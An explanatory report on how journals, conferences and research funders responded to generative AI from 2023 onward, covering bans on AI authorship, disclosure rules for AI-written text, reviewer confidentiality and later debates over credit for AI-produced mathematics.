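# How scientific publishers and research funders responded to generative AI, 2023–2025

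## Who set the rules for papers and grants when ChatGPT arrived?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from a user's instructions. The kind that produces text is called a large language model (LLM). On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that runs on an LLM, and within weeks researchers were using it to write parts of scientific papers. During 2023 journals, publishers, conferences and research funders set rules on what authors, grant applicants and reviewers could do with such tools, and many have since revised those rules.

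No single authority governs scientific publishing or research funding. In early 2023 an author could send one paper to a *Nature* journal, which allowed text written with ChatGPT if the author disclosed it, and another to a leading AI conference, which prohibited such text. This section explains how that came about by describing who handles papers and grant applications and how each of them can enforce its rules.

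### How a paper reaches publication

Authors write a manuscript and choose a venue, meaning a journal or a conference. One of them, the corresponding author, submits it and handles the journal's paperwork, on matters such as ethics approval and conflicts of interest, as well as questions during review and after publication. An editor reads the manuscript first and may turn it down at once, which editors call desk rejection. Otherwise the editor asks a few researchers in the same field to assess it, a process called peer review. After receiving their reports, the editor rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, sometimes over several rounds. Many authors also post the manuscript on a preprint server such as arXiv or medRxiv, a public website that carries papers before peer review.

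Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which follow a fixed schedule. Researchers serve as program chairs for one year's meeting. They issue a call for papers with a deadline, recruit reviewers, appoint area chairs to oversee them, and announce all the decisions together.

Journal editors, publishers and learned societies can all set rules for papers. The editor of a single journal writes its instructions to authors, while a publisher can write one rule for every title it owns. Springer Nature did this in January 2023, when it added two rules on LLMs to its guide for authors; NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces them. One of its journals, Histochemistry and Cell Biology, then adopted the rules with immediate effect in *Guidelines for Use of Large Language Models (including ChatGPT)*, with a small change to where in the paper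 authors should report their use. A rule from the Dutch publisher Elsevier can cover more than 2,800 journals, by Chemistry World's count. Learned societies, the membership bodies of a discipline or of science as a whole, also own journals and set policy for them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, publishes *Science*.

Conference chairs have the narrowest reach and the fewest people to consult. The chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) included a sentence about LLMs in their 2023 call for papers less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. In their *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM*, they limited the rule to that year and promised to revisit it. Other organisers adopt rules that already exist. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues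 (2024) advise computing conferences either to write their own procedures for reporting violations and retracting papers or to announce that they follow those of a society or publisher.

### How a grant application reaches a decision

A funder is a public agency or charity that awards research grants. A researcher writes the application, and the researcher's university usually submits it and receives the money if it succeeds. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a staff member called a scientific review officer manages a study section, a panel of scientists who assess the applications. An advisory council reviews them again, and the NIH institute that would pay for the work makes the decision. Applicants may not contact the reviewers or send them data directly, and must submit any additions through official channels, as NIH sets out in its guidance on the integrity of review.

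Funders set the rules for both applicants and reviewers. An author who dislikes one publisher's policy can submit to another, but a biomedical researcher in the United States has few alternatives to NIH.

### What happens to someone who breaks a rule

A journal can reject a manuscript, and after publication it can correct or retract the paper. A retraction is a published notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The editors of *Science* formally went further by writing their 2023 rule on AI into the journal's licence and editorial policies. They declared that breaking it would be scientific misconduct on a par with plagiarism or altered images, in a passage quoted by Webster University Library. Most funders define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An editor can allege it, but the author's employer normally investigates. Medical editors' guidance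 likewise sends authorship disputes to the institution where the authors did the work.

Conference chairs can desk-reject a submission, but they have little power over an author after the meeting. The ICML chairs said they would handle suspected breaches of their LLM rule like suspected plagiarism. They planned no automated screening and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern about it.

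Funders have the heaviest sanctions because they control the money. They can refuse an application, withhold or recover payments, and refer a case for investigation as misconduct. NIH can also end a reviewer's service, inform the reviewer's university, refer the case to government investigators, or seek debarment, which excludes a person from funding across the federal government.

### Guidance that journals adopt by choice

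Many editors took their wording on AI from three advisory bodies. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) is a membership organisation whose guidance many journals follow. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) do similar work for medicine. Their texts bind authors only where a journal or publisher adopts them. COPE publishes position statements on questions its guidance does not yet cover, and it issued one on AI tools and authorship in February 2023. The publications committee of the American Mathematical Society then adopted that text, which appears in the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the publisher EDP Sciences announced that it was aligning with COPE.

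The advisory bodies also leaned on one another. COPE's statement cited WAME, and WAME rested its own recommendation against chatbot authors largely on the authorship criteria of the ICMJE. Those criteria therefore mattered well beyond the journals that formally apply them. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* reserves authorship for people who meet all four:

1. They contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
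2. They drafted the paper or reviewed its intellectual content critically.
3. They gave final approval to the version for publication.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity receive a proper investigation and an answer.

Accountability, the fourth criterion, became the main reason journals refused to accept AI systems as authors. The ICMJE did not intend the criteria to exclude colleagues, and anyone who meets the first should have the chance to meet the others. People who meet fewer than four belong in the acknowledgments, including those who only raised money, supervised the group in a general way, or helped with writing and proofreading. Editors therefore already had a place to record writing help from non-authors.

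The ICMJE authorship criteria have critics. The UK Research Integrity Office, which dates the ICMJE statement to 1985, asks in *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge* how far rules written by medical editors suit other fields. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes the criteria as not always practical and notes that papers often list "honorary" authors who do not meet them. Journals were therefore holding chatbots to a standard that some human authors also failed to meet.

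### Why reviewers must keep submissions secret

Reviewers may see unpublished results that a rival could rush into print, or plans for experiments that nobody has yet run. ICML's 2023 call for papers therefore forbade reviewers to share privileged information or use it for anything except reviewing. NIH says confidentiality also lets reviewers speak candidly and protects the trade secrets and commercial information in applications. Its reviewers may not show an application to anyone without an official part in the review. Before they can open one, they must sign a certification of confidentiality, and a false statement there can bring up to five years in prison. Panelists at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) also sign a confidentiality statement, as WashU (2023) reminded its researchers.

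NIH's confidentiality rules for peer review were in writing before ChatGPT existed. NIH issued a notice on confidentiality in March 2014 (NIH, 2014). In March 2020 the HHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that NIH enforced its confidentiality rules but could do more against undue foreign influence on reviewers, and recommended measures including regular training for all reviewers. In December 2021 NIH replaced the 2014 notice with *Maintaining Security and Confidentiality in NIH Peer Review*. *Important information for reviewers of federal grants* (2022), an email from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai to its staff, lists the new notice's penalties, which range from dismissal as a reviewer to possible criminal charges.

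Confidential files had reached a technology company by accident before. In an open letter to its reviewers, NIH described how one of them had downloaded review materials in a way that let Google index them and show them in search results. Chatbots made this kind of mistake much easier, because whatever a user types goes to the company that runs the chatbot. *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Pournaras, 2023) lists notices that ChatGPT displayed to users, including a warning that OpenAI's trainers might review conversations and a request not to share sensitive information. ChatGPT was therefore a public tool, meaning an AI service that may store, share or train on what users enter. A reviewer who pasted in an application would be giving it to an outsider, so NIH treated the practice as a breach of its existing rules.

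### What ChatGPT could do at its release

ChatGPT answered questions in fluent prose, took follow-up questions, found faults in computer code and drafted text on almost any subject. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that slightly rewording a question could change the reply. It could not search the internet, and its knowledge stopped in 2021. When Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, asked it for references, it cited works that do not exist. Researchers in Chicago had it write fake abstracts based on published papers, and human reviewers recognised only 68% of them, while wrongly flagging 14% of the genuine ones. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested it on 350 sample questions from the US medical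 licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%. Depending on the exam and the style of question, it scored between 52% and 75% when answers that the graders judged indeterminate were left out, and between 36% and 62% when they were counted.

### The first papers with an AI among the authors

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write a paper about itself, which became the preprint *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* The journal's submission form required a last name for the first author, so GPT-3's was entered as "None". The form also asked whether all authors consented to publication. Osmanovic Thunström writes in *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself* that she asked GPT-3, which answered yes.

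Alser and Waisberg counted four papers that credited ChatGPT, two in journals and two as preprints, although one of the four is this GPT-3 preprint. The other three appeared in December 2022. The first was an editorial on nursing education by Siobhan O'Connor of the University of Manchester, online from 16 December. Dunne's *Can ChatGPT be your coauthor?* still cites it under its original byline, "O'Connor S, ChatGPT". *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager* (Zhavoronkov, 2022), an article on the anti-ageing drug rapamycin, followed on 21 December. Most of it is ChatGPT's answer to a single request. The same day, medRxiv posted the preprint of the medical exam study, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2022), with ChatGPT as third of twelve authors. Alser and Waisberg thought this credit especially odd because the human authors had analysed ChatGPT's answers,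 which made it closer to a research participant.

Some of these bylines were later changed. *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"* (O'Connor, 2023) amended the editorial on 6 February, and its database record now names O'Connor alone. Three days later, *PLOS Digital Health* published the exam study with eleven human authors. In March, *Critical Care* published a correction (Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli, 2023) to an article on AI in scientific writing, limiting the byline to its three human authors to comply with Springer Nature's new policy.

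### The main decisions of 2023

- Early January: ICML prohibits LLM-generated text in papers for its 2023 conference, except as part of an experiment.
- 10 January: ACL (2023), the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, publishes a policy on AI writing assistance.
- 24 January: Springer Nature refuses LLMs as authors and requires researchers to document their use, as Shields (2023), in *Guidelines announced by "Nature" for the use of Large-Language Models in scholarship*, noted the next day.
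- 26 January: The *Science* journals ban AI-generated text, figures and images, along with AI authors.
- 31 January: The JAMA Network of medical journals rejects AI authors, discourages AI-generated text and, as NIEHS reported, requires authors to describe any they include.
- 13 February: COPE (2023) states that AI tools cannot be authors and that authors must disclose their use.
- 14 March: Cambridge University Press announces its first AI policy, with a ban on AI authors and a duty to declare AI use, according to Library Learning Space (2023).
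- By 21 March: Elsevier permits AI to improve language and readability, with disclosure.
- May: The ICMJE adds a passage on AI to its recommendations.
- 23 June: NIH prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or critique applications, according to AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023).
- 19 September: A group of UK funders, including Wellcome, issues a joint statement on AI in applications and their assessment.
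- 20 October: Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, set out a common position for bioethics and humanities journals.
- 14 December: NSF tells reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools that it has not approved.

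## Why did journals refuse to accept an AI system as an author?

Editors refused because an author has to answer for a paper after it appears, and they judged that no AI system could. They agreed on this sooner than on anything else about AI. ChatGPT's first bylines appeared in December 2022, and by the end of May 2023 Springer Nature, the *Science* journals, the JAMA Network, Elsevier and all three advisory bodies had ruled out AI authors. Those bylines prompted the new policies, according to *No artificial intelligence authors, for now* (Hufton, 2023), an editorial in the Elsevier journal *Patterns*.

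The rule was also easy to apply because an editor can check a byline for an AI system's name, even though nobody can reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote a given paragraph.

### The statements of early 2023

*Nature* announced its ground rules in a January editorial, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*. Its editors worried that researchers would come to depend on software that "works in a fundamentally opaque manner". Their only stated reason for rejecting AI tools as authors was that authorship brings accountability, which the tools cannot take on. The journal's standing policy, reproduced in UC Merced Library's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI*, is slightly more cautious: LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", which leaves the editors room to change their minds.

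JAMA's editors followed on 31 January. Under their policy, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *JAMA on whether AI can be included as a co-author on publications* (2023), "nonhuman" technologies do not qualify for authorship and the human authors must take responsibility for anything the tools produce. The editors did not object to AI in publishing as such. They noted in the accompanying editorial, reposted in IOMC's *Nonhuman "Authors" and Implications for the Integrity of Scientific Publication* (2023), that journals already used AI tools to look for plagiarism and altered images and to check references.

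On 13 February COPE added two legal reasons to the argument about responsibility. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot state whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE also made human authors liable for any breach of publication ethics in the parts of a paper that a tool had written.

WAME made the fullest case against AI authorship, in recommendations first issued on 20 January and revised on 31 May. Writing for its board, Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* that in most countries an author must be a legal person. A chatbot cannot give final approval to a paper or be accountable for it, as the ICMJE criteria require. It also cannot understand a conflict-of-interest statement or legally sign one, and it has no affiliation apart from its developer. They made whoever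 submits a paper responsible for ensuring that everyone named as an author meets the criteria.

In May 2023, the ICMJE allowed researchers to write and revise manuscripts with chatbots if they described how they had done so, but told them not to list the tools as authors, as MDedge reported in *Is ChatGPT a friend or foe of medical publishing?* According to EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023), the committee added guidance on AI to several parts of its recommendations, including those on authorship and the duties of peer reviewers.

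### The argument and its premises

Taken together, the statements make this argument:

1. An author must answer for the work if someone questions it.
2. An author must approve the final version.
3. An author must declare conflicts of interest.
4. An author must be able to deal with copyright.
5. An AI system can do none of these things.
6. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.

The premise about copyright is probably the weakest. An author who dies before publication cannot sign a licence either, but journals still list them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets dead authors remain on a paper with the permission of their estate or next of kin, according to the policy quoted in Silicon Reckoner's 2026 blog post *Quick clarification on authorship*. If relatives can handle the paperwork for a dead author, a company could presumably do so for its model. Something close to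 this happened in February 2026, when four theoretical physicists posted a paper with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe Weil as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

Legislators could also change the law. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, consider the possibility that AI systems will gain legal status, as corporations did in the United States more than 130 years ago. They doubt this will happen soon, since US courts have so far upheld refusals to grant AI systems copyrights or patents. Even if it did happen, they would not list AI systems as authors, because they regard authorship as an ethical matter rather than a legal one.

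Conflicts of interest raise a similar difficulty. The most obvious interest behind a model is its seller's, which a human co-author can declare.

The requirement that authors approve the paper seems a stronger reason to exclude AI systems, although a model can easily meet it in form. Osmanovic Thunström asked GPT-3 whether it consented to publication and got the answer yes. Resnik and colleagues reply that valid consent requires someone who can make an informed choice in light of their own values. That seems right, but it makes a model's approval worthless for the same reason as its acceptance of responsibility, so the case against AI authorship rests mostly on accountability.

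A chatbot such as ChatGPT cannot answer for a paper, and nobody could ever hold it to account. A dead author cannot answer for a paper either, but was a person whom colleagues could question and an employer could discipline when the work was done. The surviving authors can also take over responsibility for the dead author's work.

A model can answer for its work only in the narrow sense that a reader can ask why it chose a method and get a reply. It has nothing to lose, whereas a scientist who invents data may lose a job, a grant or a reputation, and that risk gives other people some reason to trust the paper. One reader of the Silicon Reckoner post commented that accountability means something only if it can make a difference to whoever bears it.

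Resnik and colleagues make a more demanding argument, which distinguishes causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the parent is responsible because the parent had a duty to supervise. They argue that, likewise, a model may cause an error in a paper, but the researcher who used it is to blame. To be responsible itself, a model would need to understand its duties and have its own motivation to carry them out. They think current systems lack required properties such as consciousness and moral emotions, but they accept that the question is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar. Journals don't need to settle that question to refuse AI authorship, because no editor or university has any useful way to sanction a model.

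### Human authors who cannot check the whole paper

The main argument of *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) is that many human authors cannot vouch for every part of a paper either. Levy, a philosopher, describes medical trials run at many sites, where a specialist at one site may have expertise nobody else on the team shares but be unable to comment usefully on the rest of the project. Another author may analyse the data without much understanding of the hypothesis. In the largest collaborations, Levy argues, not even the lead author can confirm that everyone collected and analysed the data properly. A strict reading of the ICMJE criteria would therefore exclude many people medical journals now list as authors.

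Levy sees three ways out:

- Journals could drop accountability as a criterion and list anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. They might then have to accept AI systems.
- They could apply the criteria strictly and create a lesser category, "authorship-lite", for everyone else. Some large studies would then have no authors at all.
- They could require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

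Levy considers the last option the least disruptive, because most of the people journals now list as authors seem to meet it. It would still exclude AI, since a model cannot take responsibility even for its own share of the work. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the ICMJE's wording than to the rule against AI authors.

This reading may also fit the wording fairly well. Under the fourth ICMJE criterion, authors must ensure that questions about the work are properly investigated and answered. A statistician who doesn't understand the biology can do that by bringing in a colleague who does. Levy considers this reading and rejects it as too lax, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could also meet the criterion. But the coordinator would fail the first criterion, a substantial contribution to the work, and the ICMJE requires all four. On this reading, members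 of a large consortium can promise to get questions answered and face consequences if they break that promise, which a model cannot.

### Credit for what the model did

The best reason for listing a model as an author is that a byline also records who did the work. Levy observes that researchers already ask LLMs to raise objections to their arguments and then rebut those objections, and that a person who did this well would earn co-authorship in some fields. Journals condemn ghost authorship, the practice of leaving a real contributor off the paper, but a ban on AI authors appears to require it.

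Defenders of the rule reply that authors can record a model's contribution elsewhere in the paper. WAME asked authors who used a chatbot to draft text to give the prompts, and those who used one to produce results to also give the tool, its version, and the date and time of the query. *AI and authorship*, a set of norms from September 2026, also requires authors to name the provider and the specific tasks. These details are a better record than a byline, which shows that a model took part but not what it did.

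Resnik and colleagues add that such a record helps investigators when something goes wrong. They also suggest giving a tracking number, like a microscope's serial number, to each AI research agent, a system that can carry out research tasks with little supervision. Other researchers could then find out whether a particular system tends to make a certain kind of error.

Some people, including another commenter on the Silicon Reckoner post, would prefer to list a model as a co-author and hold its human co-authors responsible for the work. The commenter's reason was that the ACM already holds every author responsible for the entire paper. This would make AI use more visible, but readers could no longer assume that each name belongs to someone who will answer for the work, which is a large part of what a byline is for.

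The defenders' reply works only if authors disclose their use of AI. When JAMA updated its guidance, RheumNow reported that disclosure rates remained very low and that some authors did not disclose because they feared biased reviews. Mathematicians seem to be more open. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

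Leaving a model's name off a paper does the model no obvious harm, since it does not need a job or a grant. Other researchers may lose out, however, because authorship counts in hiring, promotion and funding, and an author who does not disclose a model's work receives credit that a competitor had to earn.

### Papers whose main ideas came from a model

The editors who wrote the 2023 statements were dealing with chatbots that helped people write. Within two years, some conference organisers were asking what would happen if a model led the research. The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (2025) reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as first author. This made the model's share of the work visible, but the AI system still could not correct the paper or respond to a complaint, so humans kept those duties.

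In 2026 the question of AI authorship became pressing in mathematics, where models had begun to produce whole proofs. When OpenAI presented ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it published a statement on attribution, which Silicon Reckoner quotes. The company said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments and that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a program that checks proofs. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, but argued that claiming human authorship of such a proof would misrepresent how it was produced.

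Practices for crediting AI vary. *Quanta* reported that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while its competitor Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which reserves credit for humans and which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration lists among the field's values that results have specific authors "who take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness". It also asks researchers to disclose their use of AI, according to the London Mathematical Society.

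OpenAI's statement separates responsibility from credit, which the declaration's drafters join. One drafter complained to the blog Silicon Reckoner that the company had cleverly taken "all responsibility and no credit". The blog describes the declaration's position as political and not deducible from the concept of an author, which seems correct. The accountability argument shows that someone who can answer for a paper must stand behind it, but not that this person should also get credit for the discovery. Until recently, journals had little reason to separate the two, because the people who answered for a paper had usually also had its ideas.

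Under the ICMJE criteria, a paper can have no author if a model produced all the ideas. The model made the substantial contribution and may have drafted the paper, but it cannot approve the final version or be accountable for the work. The company's staff can do both, but they may have contributed nothing to the ideas, in which case nobody meets all four criteria.

Resnik and colleagues discuss this as the "no eligible authors" problem. They recommend that researchers involve themselves more from the start, at each important decision. Where that has not happened, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment, although Resnik and colleagues admit this is less than ideal. The advice suits a laboratory planning a study, but it is less convincing for a finished and correct proof, where people would be adding work mainly to earn a place on the byline.

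The ACM's rules are even stricter. Every author must be an identifiable human, and collective authorship is not allowed, so its journals would have to reject papers signed by "OpenAI" as well as papers signed by Claude. Silicon Reckoner concludes that OpenAI would need to find human authors to publish any of its ten results in an ACM journal.

The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow has instead suggested drawing the line at a model's public release. Writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow accepted OpenAI as the author of a proof from one of its unreleased models. Fortnow regards a publicly released model as a tool, so a researcher who solves an open problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not add its maker as an author. This distinction makes more sense as a rule about accountability than about contribution, since the same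 model could do the same work before and after release. Anyone can question or rerun a public model, but only the company can explain how an unreleased one reached a result.

Mathematics papers need someone accountable for them even when a program such as Lean has checked the proof. A proof that Lean accepts does not depend on anybody's reputation, but the Leiden drafters warn that errors can enter in the translation between the formal version and the one people read. Somebody has to confirm that the theorem in the paper is the one Lean checked. The need is greater in laboratory science, because no program can confirm that an experiment took place as described.

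Accountability offers much less help with disputes over where an idea came from, because a company can take full responsibility for a proof's correctness and still be unable to say whose ideas went into it. In September 2026 the mathematician Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations had followed a direction that the company learned about from research by Buckmaster and a colleague, Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster also suggested that private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have played a part. OpenAI said that it had not accessed the two researchers' specific user data while pursuing the proof. It called an indirect connection through de-identified data unlikely, but could not rule it out.

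## Why did some venues ban AI-written text while others asked for disclosure?

Editors agreed that a human had to answer for every paper, but they still had to decide how much of its text a chatbot could write. In January 2023, the *Science* journals prohibited generated text because they considered it unoriginal, and ICML prohibited it because its chairs wanted more time to think. That same month, *Nature* and the JAMA Network let authors use chatbots if they disclosed it. Some bans and disclosure rules allowed similar uses. ICML let authors polish their own prose with a chatbot, and Elsevier, which asked for disclosure, let them do little more than that.

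### The ban at *Science* and its reversal

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, based their ban on a licence that had for years required authors to certify that their work was "an original". He argued in an editorial that this word alone ruled out text from ChatGPT, because such text was "plagiarized from ChatGPT".

Thorp exempted datasets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of a study. The written policy also let the editors grant exceptions, as two of them, Vinson and Kmec, later showed in their slides, *AI in Publishing*.

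Thorp also had a broader reason. Most misconduct at the journals, in Thorp's experience, came from too little human attention. Authors took shortcuts with Photoshop or copied text, and their co-authors, reviewers and editors did not look closely enough. Thorp seems to have worried that fluent writing software would encourage more shortcuts.

On 16 November 2023, less than ten months later, the *Science* journals dropped their ban on AI-written text. The new guidelines, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), let authors use AI in their research or as a writing aid if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgements. Authors also had to give the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. AI-generated images still needed the editors' explicit permission, which they would grant only in certain situations,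 such as for papers about AI.

Thorp and Valda Vinson, the executive editor, said they had first taken a "very restrictive stance" while they watched how scientists responded. They said the new rules reflected changes at bodies including the ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, had criticised the ban in March in *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023). In a reply to a reader of that article, he said the *Science* editors believed a cautious rule would be easier to relax than a lenient one would be to tighten.

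The *Science* journals have since relaxed the rule on text further. In January 2026 Thorp wrote that authors could use an LLM to edit a paper for clarity, or to help gather references, without disclosing it, according to a Chinese translation in Bio-Design and Manufacturing's *抵制 AI 垃圾* (2026). They still had to disclose AI drafting and could not use AI to make figures. The editorial was about "AI slop", or low-quality machine-made material. According to the summary in Phelan's *First Editorial of 2026* (2026), Thorp argued that the journals are less susceptible to it because they are a small family and can put more human effort into each paper.

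### ICML's ban and the clarification

ICML's chairs met resistance much sooner. VentureBeat reported that AI researchers were arguing on Twitter about the ban within two days of the call for papers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked whether small and medium-sized models were acceptable, since spell checkers and predictive keyboards are language models too. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research called the rule "shortsighted". Ethan Perez of Anthropic objected that it fell hardest on colleagues who were not native English speakers.

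That same week, ICML's chairs clarified that they were prohibiting only text produced entirely by a model. They said authors could use LLMs to edit or polish their own writing, and compared this to using Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar and style.

They called the rule conservative because they had not had time to study how ChatGPT would affect reviewing and publication. It was not yet clear whether generated text was new or derived from existing work, or whether it belonged to the user, the company that trained the model or the people who wrote the training text. Their decisions affected researchers' careers, so they chose to be careful.

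The chairs also acknowledged that generated text is hard to detect, which helps explain why they ran no detection software. Every false alarm would have put an innocent author through the process for suspected plagiarism.

### What other venues required

*Nature* set no limit on what authors could use an LLM for, as long as they documented it. Its editors argued that science depends on openness about methods, whatever technology is in fashion. They were only slightly more hopeful than ICML about detecting AI-written text. They thought a careful reader could spot ChatGPT's raw output, especially in passages longer than a few paragraphs, but expected the models to improve quickly.

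Elsevier also limited the purpose, allowing authors to use AI in writing only to improve readability and language. They had to add a short section before the reference list, using wording the publisher supplied. In it they named the tool, gave their reason for using it, and declared that they had checked the result and took full responsibility for it. They did not have to declare ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of policies copied in 2023, reproduces this rule and many others.

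*The Lancet*, an Elsevier journal, stated the limit more fully, barring authors from using AI for researchers' own tasks, such as producing scientific insights, interpreting data or drawing conclusions. A paragraph drafted entirely by a chatbot was therefore unacceptable at both *The Lancet* and ICML, although only ICML called its rule a prohibition.

Several other publishers distinguished between editing and drafting with AI. The *Physical Review* journals let authors use chatbots only to polish, condense or lightly edit their writing. Emerald, a British publisher, allowed AI copy-editing but not an AI-written abstract or literature review. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* discouraged AI-generated text in research reports and barred it from editorials and opinion pieces, because its editors wanted the writer's own view. *Blood*, a haematology journal, refused AI-written text but accepted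 graphics made with AI if the legend explained the tool's role.

*Blood*'s policy was unusual, and its publisher, the American Society of Hematology, seems to have reversed it. By 2026 the society allowed AI-written text if it was disclosed, but restricted AI-generated images, according to *Blood Advances*, a page in the guide to journal policies by the illustration-software company BioRender.

The chairs of ACL's 2023 conference wrote the most detailed rules. Instead of one rule for all AI use, ACL set out what authors should do in each case:

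- **Polishing the author's own text:** no disclosure.
- **Predictive keyboards and similar aids:** no disclosure.
- **Searching for literature:** read and discuss the papers found, as with any search engine.
- **Describing well-known concepts:** state where the generated text appears and convince reviewers that it is accurate and properly cited.
- **New ideas that the authors then developed themselves:** acknowledge the model and look for earlier sources of the idea.
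- **New ideas and the text presenting them:** discouraged, although authors could make a case to the reviewers.
- **Writing code:** acknowledge the tool, for example in the file that accompanies the code, and check for plagiarism.

Authors reported their use of AI by answering a new question on a checklist that ACL already required. Reviewers saw the answers and could refer a paper for ethics review. ACL published the answers alongside accepted papers. The chairs wanted authors to reflect on what they had done and the field to develop its own norms, and did not intend the answers to trigger automatic desk rejection. They also considered that reviewers, who were volunteers, might not want the extra work of checking machine-written text for errors and plagiarism.

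### Were the reasons for a ban good ones?

Plagiarism usually means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. An author who names ChatGPT in the acknowledgements isn't doing that, so Thorp's charge of plagiarism supports a duty to disclose better than it supports a ban. It is also unclear whom the author would be plagiarising, since Thorp's editorial denied that ChatGPT could be an author. Staiman pointed out that whether AI-assisted writing is plagiarism depends on the definition. If plagiarism covers any text that authors did not write themselves, AI-assisted writing qualifies, but so does the work of ghostwriters whom companies hire and rarely acknowledge.

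The people who wrote a model's training data are more plausible victims. Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that ChatGPT was a tool composed of content by authors. Disclosing the tool's name does little for those writers, because readers of the acknowledgements still don't learn whose work the model drew on. ACL's chairs therefore asked submitting authors to search for the sources themselves. Staiman thought the risk of accidentally copying long passages was small.

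Uncertainty about who owned AI-written text was a better reason to wait. Publishers need authors to hold the rights they sign over, and in January 2023 the ICML chairs could not say who held the rights to such text. Publishers have since passed much of that risk to authors. By April 2025 Wiley was telling authors to confirm that a tool's provider claimed no ownership of their content and set no limits on its use, according to the Usher Institute's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025). Elsevier now gives similar instructions.

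Thorp's point about attention is the most convincing. A writer has to work out what a paragraph claims in order to draft it, but may not do so when accepting a fluent one from a chatbot. Staiman answered that writing in the sciences is a way to convey findings and that authors should welcome a faster way to do it. But Staiman accepted that stricter rules could make sense where writing is part of the research, as in ethnography. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* made a similar distinction by barring AI only from opinion pieces.

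Critics of the bans had three main objections, the first being that the bans hurt authors who write in a second language. Staiman argued that these authors are the large majority of researchers and that chatbots could let editors judge them on their science. Staiman's company sells language help to these authors, so it has an interest in the question, although free chatbots also compete with it. The editors of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* welcomed AI editing for the same reason and compared it to the commercial editing services they already recommended. ICML's clarification addressed much of this objection, but *Science*'s ban had no exemption for editing.

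ACL's chairs also cautioned that authors who are not fluent enough to notice when a chatbot has changed their meaning may be better off writing in simpler but accurate English.

Critics also doubted that anyone could separate editing from writing. A spell checker changes a word, a chatbot may rewrite the sentence, and word processors were about to include both. Disclosure rules have the same difficulty, because they must define which uses authors don't need to disclose, and publishers have defined these differently. By April 2025, Springer Nature no longer required a statement for AI copy-editing, in which it included changes of wording, but Elsevier still did. Elsevier now exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation but requires a statement when a tool substantially changes sentence structure.

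Misjudging the rules had much worse consequences under a ban, however. Authors unsure whether Elsevier wanted a declaration could add one, but those who misread what *Science* allowed in early 2023 had committed misconduct. Staiman feared that many would do so unknowingly, citing a *Nature* poll in which 80% of authors had already experimented with ChatGPT.

The last objection was that editors could not enforce a ban. The Hastings Center reported that the bioethics editors who issued a joint statement in October 2023 called the *Science* rule too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce. In *Navigating the light and shadow of scientific publishing*, Palmisani, Segelcke and Vollert (2024) predicted that some policies would not last because generated text and code were becoming too good to detect.

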